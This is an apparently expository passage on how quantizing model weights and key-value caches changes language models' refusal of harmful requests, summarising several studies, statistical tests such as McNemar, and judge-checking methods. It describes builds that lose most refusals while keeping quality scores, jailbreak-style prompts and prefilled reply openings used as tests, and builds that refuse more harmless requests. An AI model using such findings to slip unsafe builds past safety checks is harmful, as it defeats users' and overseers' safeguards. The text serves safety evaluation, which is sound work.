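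In the same study, Manino and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, with somewhat reassuring results. They took 208 properties that other tools had already disproved for real-valued networks and reran the counterexamples on the C versions. For 206 of them, a counterexample still worked. This suggests that rounding rarely fixes a network that already fails. It doesn't show how often rounding breaks a network that was safe, which matters more for a proof.

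### What to record with a bit width

A robustness result applies to a particular computation, so a report of it should include enough detail for someone else to repeat that computation. Sharing the network file isn't enough, because ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the order of arithmetic operations.

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Format | Weights in E4M3 with a maximum of 448, one step size per output channel; activations in bfloat16 |
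| Rounding and overflow | To nearest, ties to even; values out of range clipped |
| Accumulator | FP32, with fused multiply-add |
| Runtime | Name and version of the library, compiler settings, convolution algorithm, batch size |
| Hardware | Exact model of the processor or graphics card, and its driver version |

For a language model, the format entry should also cover the key-value cache, because storing the cache in 8-bit floating point may affect which requests the model refuses.

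The rounding mode, which is easy to leave out, matters when a computation repeats many times. Higham's lecture gives the example of the Vancouver Stock Exchange, which set its index at 1,000 in January 1982 and rounded it down at every update. By November 1983 the index stood at 520, although the exchange seemed to be doing well. Recalculating the index correctly doubled its value.

The engineer should also run the same inputs several times at every batch size the deployed system will use. If the scores differ, the recorded settings don't fully determine the computation, and an attack that fails in one run may succeed in another. An input should then count as robust only if the attack fails under every configuration that users may encounter.

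## How refusal in language models changes with bit width

Language models are far too large for exact verifiers, so researchers measure how often they refuse harmful requests. They send a model a list of such requests, record the share it declines (its refusal rate), and repeat the test on quantized copies. Most of these tests use each request as written and don't search for a rewording that the model would answer. They therefore measure something closer to accuracy than to robust accuracy, and a model that passes may still be easy to attack.

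### What a 4-bit build contains

A build is one particular quantized copy of a model, made with one method, format and set of options. Three kinds are common:

- **GPTQ** rounds the weights of a matrix in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far.
- **AWQ** finds the channels that carry large activations and scales up their weights before rounding. With a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.35 would round to 0.25. AWQ can double it to 0.7, which rounds to 0.75, and halve the result afterwards, which gives 0.375.
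- **GGUF** is a file format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Its builds have names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, in which the digit is the nominal bit width. (The names have nothing to do with the fixed-point formats Q1, Q2 and so on.)

GPTQ and AWQ measure activations on sample text, so two builds of the same model can differ if their makers used different samples. The basic GGUF formats don't need sample text.

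The nominal width also doesn't fully describe how a model is stored or computed. In Q8_0, every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, so the format uses an average of 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at about 6 bits. LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, computes the channels with the largest activations at 16 bits. Two "4-bit" builds can therefore have different step sizes and keep different layers at higher precision.

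### Six models in eight formats

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a single-author preprint, compared 51 combinations of model and format. They cover six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. A language model acted as judge and labeled each response as a refusal or not. The table gives the largest change in the judged refusal rate for any model, in either direction, and the number of builds that failed the paper's safety checks:

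| Format | Builds compared with a baseline | Largest change in judged refusal (points) | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

Among the GGUF builds, refusal hardly changes from 8 bits down to 4, then changes more at 3 bits and still more at 2. Nearly all of the published changes are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each build was tested on about 220 prompts. A change of 2.7 percentage points would then come from six prompts, too few to rank the four widest formats.

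The AWQ and GPTQ builds don't fit this pattern. They have the same nominal width as Q4_K_M, but their largest changes are about twenty times as big. An engineer who knows only that a build has 4 bits can't tell whether to expect a change of 3 points or 50.

The table doesn't show whether any model refuses more at a narrower width than at a wider one, because it omits the direction of each change and the model it came from. The rise from 1.8 points at Q6_K to 2.6 at Q8_0 isn't evidence of a reversal, since the two figures may come from different models.

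### Builds that lose refusals but keep their quality

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if the quality has dropped. Kadadekar looked for builds that would slip through. They had to keep their quality within two points of the baseline, or improve on it, while their refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Nine builds met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal (points) |
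|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score is BERTScore, which compares a model's answers with reference answers. Llama 3.2 1B is on the list at 3 bits but not at 2. The list also excludes builds whose quality drops too far, so the model's absence at 2 bits doesn't mean that its refusals recovered.

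Rounding rarely makes a model noticeably better, so something else may also have changed in the builds that gained more than 8 points in quality. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in two other programs. A difference in how these programs present a prompt to the model could both raise quality and lower refusal. If so, rounding would account for only part of the drop of 50 to 70 points in refusal. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the quality score would have approved these builds.

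Within each model, Kadadekar also correlated every quality measure with every safety measure across builds. All 36 pairs were positively correlated in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. Many of these correlations could be noise, since each model had fewer than ten builds, but they don't support using quality as a stand-in for safety. Kadadekar says earlier compression studies, including *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), had already given reason to doubt that use. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also found that changes in refusal followed neither the number of bits per weight nor the loss in predictive quality.

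Examining the model's activations didn't identify the dangerous builds either. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in these activations. This direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in builds where most refusals had disappeared.

The wording of the refusals was more informative. A model usually opens a refusal with one of a few stock phrases, and the dangerous builds tended to lose these phrases and produce longer, more varied text. An index based on four such features flagged 22 of the 45 quantized builds for a full safety test, including all nine in the table and one borderline case. Kadadekar tuned the index on the same 45 builds, so it may do worse on others.

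### Thresholds in the key-value cache

Refusals can also disappear when the weights stay at 16 bits and only the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, has fewer. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

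$$\text{refusals lost} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refuses and the quantized model answers}}{\text{prompts the original refuses}}.$$

Each model kept most of its refusals down to some width and then lost many of them, but this width differed widely between models:

| Model | Width at which the collapse begins | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 15.2% at 4 bits, 80.2% at 2 bits |
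| DeepSeek | 3 bits | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 bits | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 bits | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits |

Larger models kept refusing at lower bit widths than smaller ones, but they could also stop refusing if the width was reduced far enough. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, was still safe at 4 bits, while a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

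In these results, the losses in refusal stay small above a threshold width and become very large below it. This is evidence that adding a bit does not often lower a model's overall refusal rate. If it did, the losses would go up and down as the width changed.

Perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor indicator of lost refusals. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, but the model had lost 15.2% of its refusals. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B predicted text much worse than before but still refused nearly everything it had previously refused.

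### Why a few large channels matter so much

Xu and colleagues explain the differences between models by where refusal is stored. Each cache entry is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few outlier channels have a much wider range than the rest. If all channels share a step size, the widest one sets it. With a largest range $R$ and $b$ bits, the step is

$$s = \frac{R}{2^b - 1}.$$

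Suppose the widest channel has a range of 60 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 2.

1. At 8 bits the step is 60/255, or about 0.24. The small channel covers more than eight steps, so most of its information survives.
2. At 4 bits the step is 60/15 = 4. The whole range of the small channel is now half a step, and almost all of its values round to the same number.
3. If the small channel has its own scale at 4 bits, its step is 2/15, or about 0.13, and it covers 15 steps.

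Refusal depends on only a few directions in the activations, while perplexity averages over all of them. Rounding can therefore erase the refusal signal and leave perplexity almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues estimate that the refusal directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the average direction, but the estimate depends on the assumption that refusal directions carry far less signal than average.

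The account leads to a test. At the layer where quantization does the most damage, the engineer measures the refusals lost with a shared scale and again with one scale per channel. The reduction is

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with one scale per channel}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}.$$

A value near 1 means that outliers made the scale too coarse for small channels that matter for refusal, so finer scales will help. A value near 0 suggests that refusal depends on the outlier channels. These already span many quantization steps, so finer scales do little, and the engineer has to keep the critical layer at 16 bits. Mistral 7B scored 0.77.

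The lost refusals may also come from one layer or many. Xu and colleagues reduced the cache to 3 bits in one layer at a time. Qwen2.5 7B lost 68.8% of its refusals when only its first layer was reduced. In Mistral 7B, 12 of the 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10%, so repairing one of them isn't enough. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes of graphics-card time and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. It recommended the right repair for all nine main models and for one from a previously unseen family.

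The account also helps explain why refusal can collapse suddenly. If most of a model's refusals have similar, narrow margins, removing one bit can make the rounding error exceed nearly all of those margins at once, as in Gemma 2 between 3 and 2 bits. If the margins or the layers involved vary more, the loss is gradual.

### Three results for an 8-bit cache

Qwen2.5 7B lost very different shares of its refusals in three 8-bit cache formats:

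| Cache format | Mantissa bits | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point, E5M2 | 2 | 30.3% |
| Floating point, E4M3 | 3 | 7.1% |
| Evenly spaced 8-bit values | none | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the floating-point losses to the short mantissas. Rounding to E5M2 can change a value by up to 12.5%, and rounding to E4M3 by up to 6.25%. Rounding to 255 even steps limits the error to about 0.2% of the full range. The result would make sense if Qwen's refusals depend partly on its largest values, where floating point is coarsest, but they didn't test this directly.

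The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the floating-point results come from vLLM, a program for serving models, while the results for the evenly spaced format come from a simulation. But E5M2 and E4M3 both ran in vLLM, and the loss still differed between them by a factor of four.

### When a narrower build refuses more

The refusal rate can stay the same while many individual answers change. Here are the rates for two of the models on 520 harmful requests:

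| | 16-bit cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rate | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal rate | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B, refusals lost | – | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |

Mistral 7B refuses slightly more requests with a 3-bit cache than with a 16-bit one, 330 compared with 328. With the 3-bit cache, it answered 56 requests that it had refused with the 16-bit cache, and refused 58 that it had answered. Churn, the share of requests that switched between refused and answered, was therefore 22%, although the refusal rate rose by less than half a percentage point. A user who wants one of the 56 answers can now get it, despite the new refusals on other requests.

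The reversal is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate rises from 92.9% to 96.3% as the cache shrinks from 8 bits to 3, then falls sharply at 2 bits. The 3-bit version refused about 25 prompts that the original answered and answered about 8 that the original refused, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But the model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B, another model in the study, refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2% originally, and answered more than half of the unsafe prompts it had once refused.

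Weight quantization produces small reversals too. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested six models on 313 harmful prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits. These are the refusal rates of the four models with ordinary safety training:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
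| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% |

All four models refuse most often at 4 bits, but only by 1 to 11 prompts more than the originals. Refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, so the models didn't become much more likely to refuse in general. Qwen3 1.7B changes most irregularly, refusing 10 fewer prompts at 8 bits than at 16, then 16 more at 4 bits than at 8. If about 15% of its answers changed between 8 and 4 bits, a net change of 16 would be just over two standard errors, which is weak evidence because this is the most extreme of several comparisons. The model's share of harmful answers didn't reverse direction as its refusals did, falling from 20.4% at 16 bits to 20.1% at 8 and 18.8% at 4.

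Quantization can change a model's internal signals and its behaviour in different directions. Prosvirnin and colleagues read words related to danger and refusal from a model's activations before it answers, then measured how well those words separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For Qwen3 1.7B, the score fell from 0.895 to 0.854 at 4 bits, even though the model refused slightly more. In a copy of Qwen3 4B with its refusal direction deliberately removed, the score rose from 0.593 to 0.679. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the removal. If so, quantization can weaken the effect of a precise change to the weights, whether that change made the model safer or less safe.

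Earlier work also found non-monotonic effects on refusal. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) reported that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

*Smaller = Weaker?*, a 2025 study of code-writing models, compared quantized models with the originals on prompts altered with random capital letters, synonyms, and translation into German and back. The quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of the 126 comparisons and the original in 42.86%, a split of 65 to 54 with 7 ties. The paper's conclusion gives 59.72% for the quantized models, which doesn't match its results. The split is weak evidence that quantization improves robustness, because chance alone would produce one this uneven more than a third of the time, even if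 the comparisons were independent.

The paper's score is also unstable because it divides the original model's drop in performance by the quantized model's. If a rewording makes the original fail five more problems and the quantized model fail one more, the score is 5, although the drops differ by only four problems. Under the translation attack, the 8-bit version was the most robust of the three versions in five of the twelve models, the original in four and the 4-bit version in two. In the remaining model, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions did about equally well. Because the scores are so unstable, the five models that did best at 8 bits are weak evidence that robustness really rises and then falls as bit width decreases.

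### Model, method or measure

These studies conflict partly because they quantized different things. Qwen2.5 7B has the most fragile cache of the models above, but it seems to be the only model in Kadadekar's comparison whose AWQ and GPTQ builds both passed. A model that passes with 4-bit weights may therefore still fail with a 4-bit cache.

The quantization method also matters. At a nominal 4 bits, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points with Q4_K_M and 3.5 points with the format that Prosvirnin and colleagues used, but by more than 50 points with AWQ and GPTQ. This difference is surprising because *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods tend to make larger errors on the same passages of web text, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods. However, a correlation doesn't measure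 how large the errors are, and harmful requests may behave differently from web text. The sample text that AWQ and GPTQ rely on could also contribute if it contains few harmful requests. Testing the same model with several methods in the same software would help separate these explanations.

The effect varies just as much between models quantized with the same method. GPTQ lowered refusal by 68 points in Llama 3.2 1B, 21 in Llama 3.2 3B and 12 in Mistral 7B. The smallest model lost the most, whereas in *Smaller = Weaker?* mainly small models became more robust. These results don't necessarily conflict, because refusing harmful requests and writing correct code are different abilities.

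The way a study counts refusals can change its results more than the bit width does. Many studies, including *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), count refusals by looking for stock phrases. In Kadadekar's data, phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points on one Mistral 7B build. Which builds count as dangerous can also depend on the measure. Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S is on the list of nine with a loss of 13.6 points, but judged refusal changed by at most 8.2 points in that format, below the ten-point limit.

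*Silent Alarm* includes an extreme example, a version of Qwen3 4B trained to point out that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative. Phrase matching gave it a refusal rate of 0% at all three widths. The study's other measure, an automatic grader, classified about a third of the model's answers as harmful, probably because it misclassified some of the alternatives as help with the original request.

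The loss of refusals also depends on the kind of conversation. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on single requests but none in a set of longer conversations in which the user gradually built up trust or changed the subject. Qwen2.5 7B lost 75% of its refusals in the same longer conversations.

Most of these studies made the model choose its most likely next word every time. Deployed models often sample their words instead, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts switch between refusal and compliance when only the random seed and the temperature change. This is about as much as the churn in Mistral 7B with a 4-bit or 3-bit cache. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) note that safety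 tests usually treat bit width and temperature as fixed details, so they vary the two together. For a model that samples its answers, a single response per prompt can't show whether quantization or chance removed a refusal.

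## Comparing a quantized language model with its original

A quantized chat model gives different replies from its original on many prompts, but most of these differences don't mean that it refuses more or less often overall. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a single-author preprint by Ege Kaya from November 2026, shows how to tell the two apart. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized builds, in four steps:

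1. Send the same prompts to the original and to the build.
2. Count the prompts on which they differ, separately for each direction, and test whether the two counts are more unequal than chance would produce.
3. Repeat the comparison with an 8-bit build as the null, which shows how much the answers change when little should have changed.
4. Have a person check a sample of the automatic judge's labels.

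### Shift and churn

One comparison used 400 prompts, most of them harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked, at least in part. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build:

| | 4-bit build answered | 4-bit build didn't answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answered | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original didn't answer | 13 | 207 | 220 |
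| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The shift is the change in the rate, while the churn counts the changes in both directions:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{13 - 54}{400} = -10.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{13 + 54}{400} = 16.8\%.$$

If the 67 prompts had split 34 to 33, the churn would have been the same but the shift would have been close to zero, as it was with Mistral 7B's 3-bit cache.

### The paired test

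The exact McNemar test uses only the 67 prompts on which the builds differ, because the other 333 contain no information about the direction of a change. If quantization had no effect on the rate, each of the 67 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 67 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{67}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{67} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

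That is less than once in two million, so chance is a very poor explanation for the shift. Using the same prompts for both builds also reduces the standard error of the shift from 3.4 points to 2.0.

The exact test is conservative when few prompts differ. If only five do, even a 5 to 0 split gives $p = 0.06$. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their examples, 22 of 161 patients changed status, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gives $p = 0.053$ and the mid-p version gives $p = 0.035$. For the Llama build, the choice makes no practical difference.

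A high p-value doesn't show that two builds are equivalent, since the test may have had too few prompts. Kaya therefore calls a build equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval of its shift lies within 5 points of zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift $d$ when the churn is $c$, an engineer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,c}{d^2}$$

prompts. With a churn of 17%, this is about 530 prompts for a shift of 5 points and about 1,500 for a shift of 3.

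### Why gains and losses often balance

Quantization often changes many of a model's individual answers while barely changing its average score, and researchers first noticed this in accuracy tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

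Rounding corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this with margins, which are smaller on average when a model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In one 4-bit build of Llama-2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed on a test with four options per question, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If a bit more than a third of those 53 became correct, the model would gain about 20 right answers, and its accuracy would fall by only one point.

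Quantization can correct almost as many decisions as it makes wrong. When one reward model in *The Vulnerability Window* went from 16 to 4 bits, 60 of its 2,985 decisions became wrong and 59 became right. The McNemar test gives $p = 1.00$, although 4% of the decisions changed.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same in Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one answer from a fixed list. They put 31,275 questions to the original and to two 4-bit builds:

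| Build | Answers changed | Got worse | Got better | Wrong in both | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Q4_K_M has no detectable effect on accuracy, while NVFP4 clearly lowers it. A developer should report how many answers became correct and how many became incorrect, as well as the net change.

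Whether churn matters also depends on how people use the output. Reward models are often used to choose the best of many candidate answers. Across six model-quantizer pairs in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantization changed the chosen candidate on 14.6% to 65.7% of mathematics problems. The final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems, because many candidates reached the same result.

### The 8-bit null

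In another test, Kaya sent each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the opening of the reply. A positive shift means more harmful replies:

| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift (points) | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, and none of their shifts was significant, but they still changed the label on 3% to 10% of the prompts. A single flipped answer is therefore not evidence that quantization has made a model less safe.

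Only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies exactly matched the original model's. Kaya reran two original models on 100 prompts and got identical replies, so randomness in the software didn't cause the differences. Kaya attributes them to each model always choosing its most likely next word. When two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

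The 4-bit Llama build shows why churn can't replace the shift. Its label changed on 104 of the 562 prompts, 52 in each direction, so the shift was zero. On the 400 prompts without a supplied opening, its churn was slightly lower, but the shift was −10.3 points. The 8-bit build shifted by −1.3 points on those prompts, with an interval that includes zero, so the large drop is specific to the 4-bit build.

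### Changes that have nothing to do with rounding

The effects of software and batch size described earlier also occur in language models. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured them on 2,400 decisions by Clef and a smaller 9-billion-parameter version. The table gives the number of decisions that changed:

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
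| Restart of vLLM, 16 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8, 16 bits | 8 | 15 |
| Different routine for one type of layer, 16 bits | 10 | 14 |
| 16 bits to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| 16 bits to 8-bit floating point | 51 | 39 |
| 16 bits to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| 16 bits to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

Each 4-bit format changed far more decisions than any change of software did, but the 8-bit format Q8_0 changed hardly more than restarting an NVFP4 server did. A developer who runs the original model in one program and the quantized model in another can't separate the effect of quantization from the effect of the software. The two effects also don't simply add up, because changing programs can cancel a rounding effect on some prompts and increase it on others.

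The remedy is to run both versions in the same program and restart the quantized build several times. One repeat isn't enough because it can understate how much the runs vary. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's NVFP4 build three times, two of the three pairs of runs differed on 22 decisions and the other pair on 4.

An 8-bit build may also have a real effect. The 9B model's 8-bit floating-point build lost a small but statistically significant 0.20 points of accuracy on the full set of questions. If the 8-bit build shifts noticeably, the engineer needs a stricter null, such as a second run of the original after a restart.

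For methods that use sample data to set their scales, a second build made from different samples is another useful baseline for comparison. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the original models' decisions. Two builds that differed only in their sample images disagreed with each other about as often.

### Checking the judge

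An automatic judge's errors may favor one build. Kaya, the study's only human annotator, checked the judge on the test with supplied openings. Kaya labeled every pair in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. For each model, Kaya also labeled 25 random pairs that the judge had marked as both harmful and 25 that it had marked as both harmless. Kaya saw the pairs in random order, without build names.

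The human labels agreed with the judge's on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. After correcting for chance, agreement fell below the standard set in advance for two of the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labeled 21% of replies harmful, while the human labels marked 38% as harmful. Many replies had reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count these as harmful.

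This disagreement affects the estimated size of Qwen's shift much more than its direction. Among the 101 pairs where the judge had given the two replies different labels, humans labeled only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's reply harmful in 9. That difference contributes 4.4 points to the estimate for all 562 prompts, which is 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). The other 15 points come from the random samples. Each sampled pair from the "neither harmful" group stands for about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so about five pairs probably account for most of the difference between the human estimate and the judge's 6.2 points.

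Llama's drop of 10.3 points was not checked against human labels. The drop was 7.2 points under a second automatic judge, which classified each reply as unsafe or not, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

Both automatic judges were quantized models. *The Vulnerability Window* found that quantization can change a judge's decisions, so an engineer should use the same build of the judge for every model in the comparison.

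### Separating the size of the error from its pattern

A significant shift might occur because any disturbance of this size pushes the model toward refusing more, or it might depend on the particular rounding errors. To find out which, Kaya subtracted the original weights $W$ from the 4-bit weights to get the rounding error $E$, then added altered versions of $E$ to $W$. The resulting models are not quantized, but their weights have errors of a chosen size and pattern.

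The mirror image, $W - E$, reverses the sign of every error. The shuffled copies move the errors to other weights in the same group of 64, and the random copies replace them with noise of equal overall size. The shifts for Qwen2.5-3B come from the prompts with a supplied opening and those for Llama-3.2-3B from the 400 prompts without one:

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
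|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The 4-bit builds produced shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 points, and adding the real error gives nearly the same shifts, so the construction works. The shuffled and random copies produce shifts that average close to zero, and the mirror image tends to produce shifts in the opposite direction. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

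The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Neither mirror image differs significantly from the original, although both clearly differ from the real error. Llama's three shuffled copies shift by −4.8 points on average, almost half the shift from the real error. Shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group, so part of Llama's shift may depend on these sums rather than on which weight has which error.

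Six copies are also too few to show how unusual the real error is. In one random copy, Llama shifted by 6.5 points, and the real shift is less than two standard deviations from the average of the six, so the real rounding error may be an unlucky draw rather than a special kind of disturbance. The developer is affected either way, because the shipped build contains that error.

Other studies that compared quantization with artificial noise measured general abilities. According to Kaya, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) found that the two had similar effects in some model families but not in others. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that on one task, noise of matched size reproduced most or all of the damage from rounding activations, but on another it reproduced only about 60% in two models.

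### Monotonic in the size of one error

Kaya varied the error along one fixed direction, multiplying the actual quantization error by factors from −1 to 2. Refusal changed monotonically over this range. For each increase of 1 in the factor, the rate of harmful replies rose by 4.6 percentage points in Qwen, and the rate of answered prompts fell by 7.2 percentage points in Llama.

Even so, refusal need not be monotonic in bit width, because adding a bit produces a new set of rounding errors instead of just scaling down the old ones, as in the hand-built network. If the weights are spread evenly between grid values and each rounds to the nearest, halving the step makes the errors half as large on average. The new errors have a correlation of −0.25 with the old ones, so they tend slightly in the opposite direction. A shift can therefore shrink, disappear or change sign when a bit is added.

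Builds with about the same number of bits also have different errors. The table gives their shifts from the original on the same two tests. Bits per weight include the stored scales:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 | – |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
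| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded (faulty build) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Qwen's shift also appears with AWQ but not with MXFP4, while Llama's appears with MXFP4 but not with AWQ. Q4_K_M shifts neither model significantly, although it changes 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Even at the same 5.00 bits per weight, Qwen shifts with one format but not with the other. These differences may help explain why the 51-build audit and other studies of refusal disagree, since each build has its own rounding error.

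Predictive quality doesn't identify the builds that shift either. MXFP4 gave the worst text predictions in all three models but didn't shift Qwen. When Llama had half the real error, its predictions were almost as good as the original's, but its answer rate was already 5.8 points lower.

### More refusals without better judgment

Llama's 4-bit build answered fewer of the 400 prompts, which could look like an improvement in safety. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. Its refusal rate on 210 such requests rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, with 17 refused only by the 4-bit build and 5 only by the original. On 250 plainly worded safe requests, the rate hardly changed. The build seems to have become more wary of a style of writing, not better at recognizing harm. (The increase has a p-value of 0.017, but Kaya hadn't planned this test in advance and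 didn't correct the result for multiple comparisons.)

The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build changed in the opposite direction. It produced more harmful replies when the test supplied the opening of the reply. It also refused 19.6% of the plainly worded safe requests, compared with 26.0% for the original, though this difference isn't significant after correction. A comparison should therefore include harmless prompts, some of them in the same style as the harmful ones.

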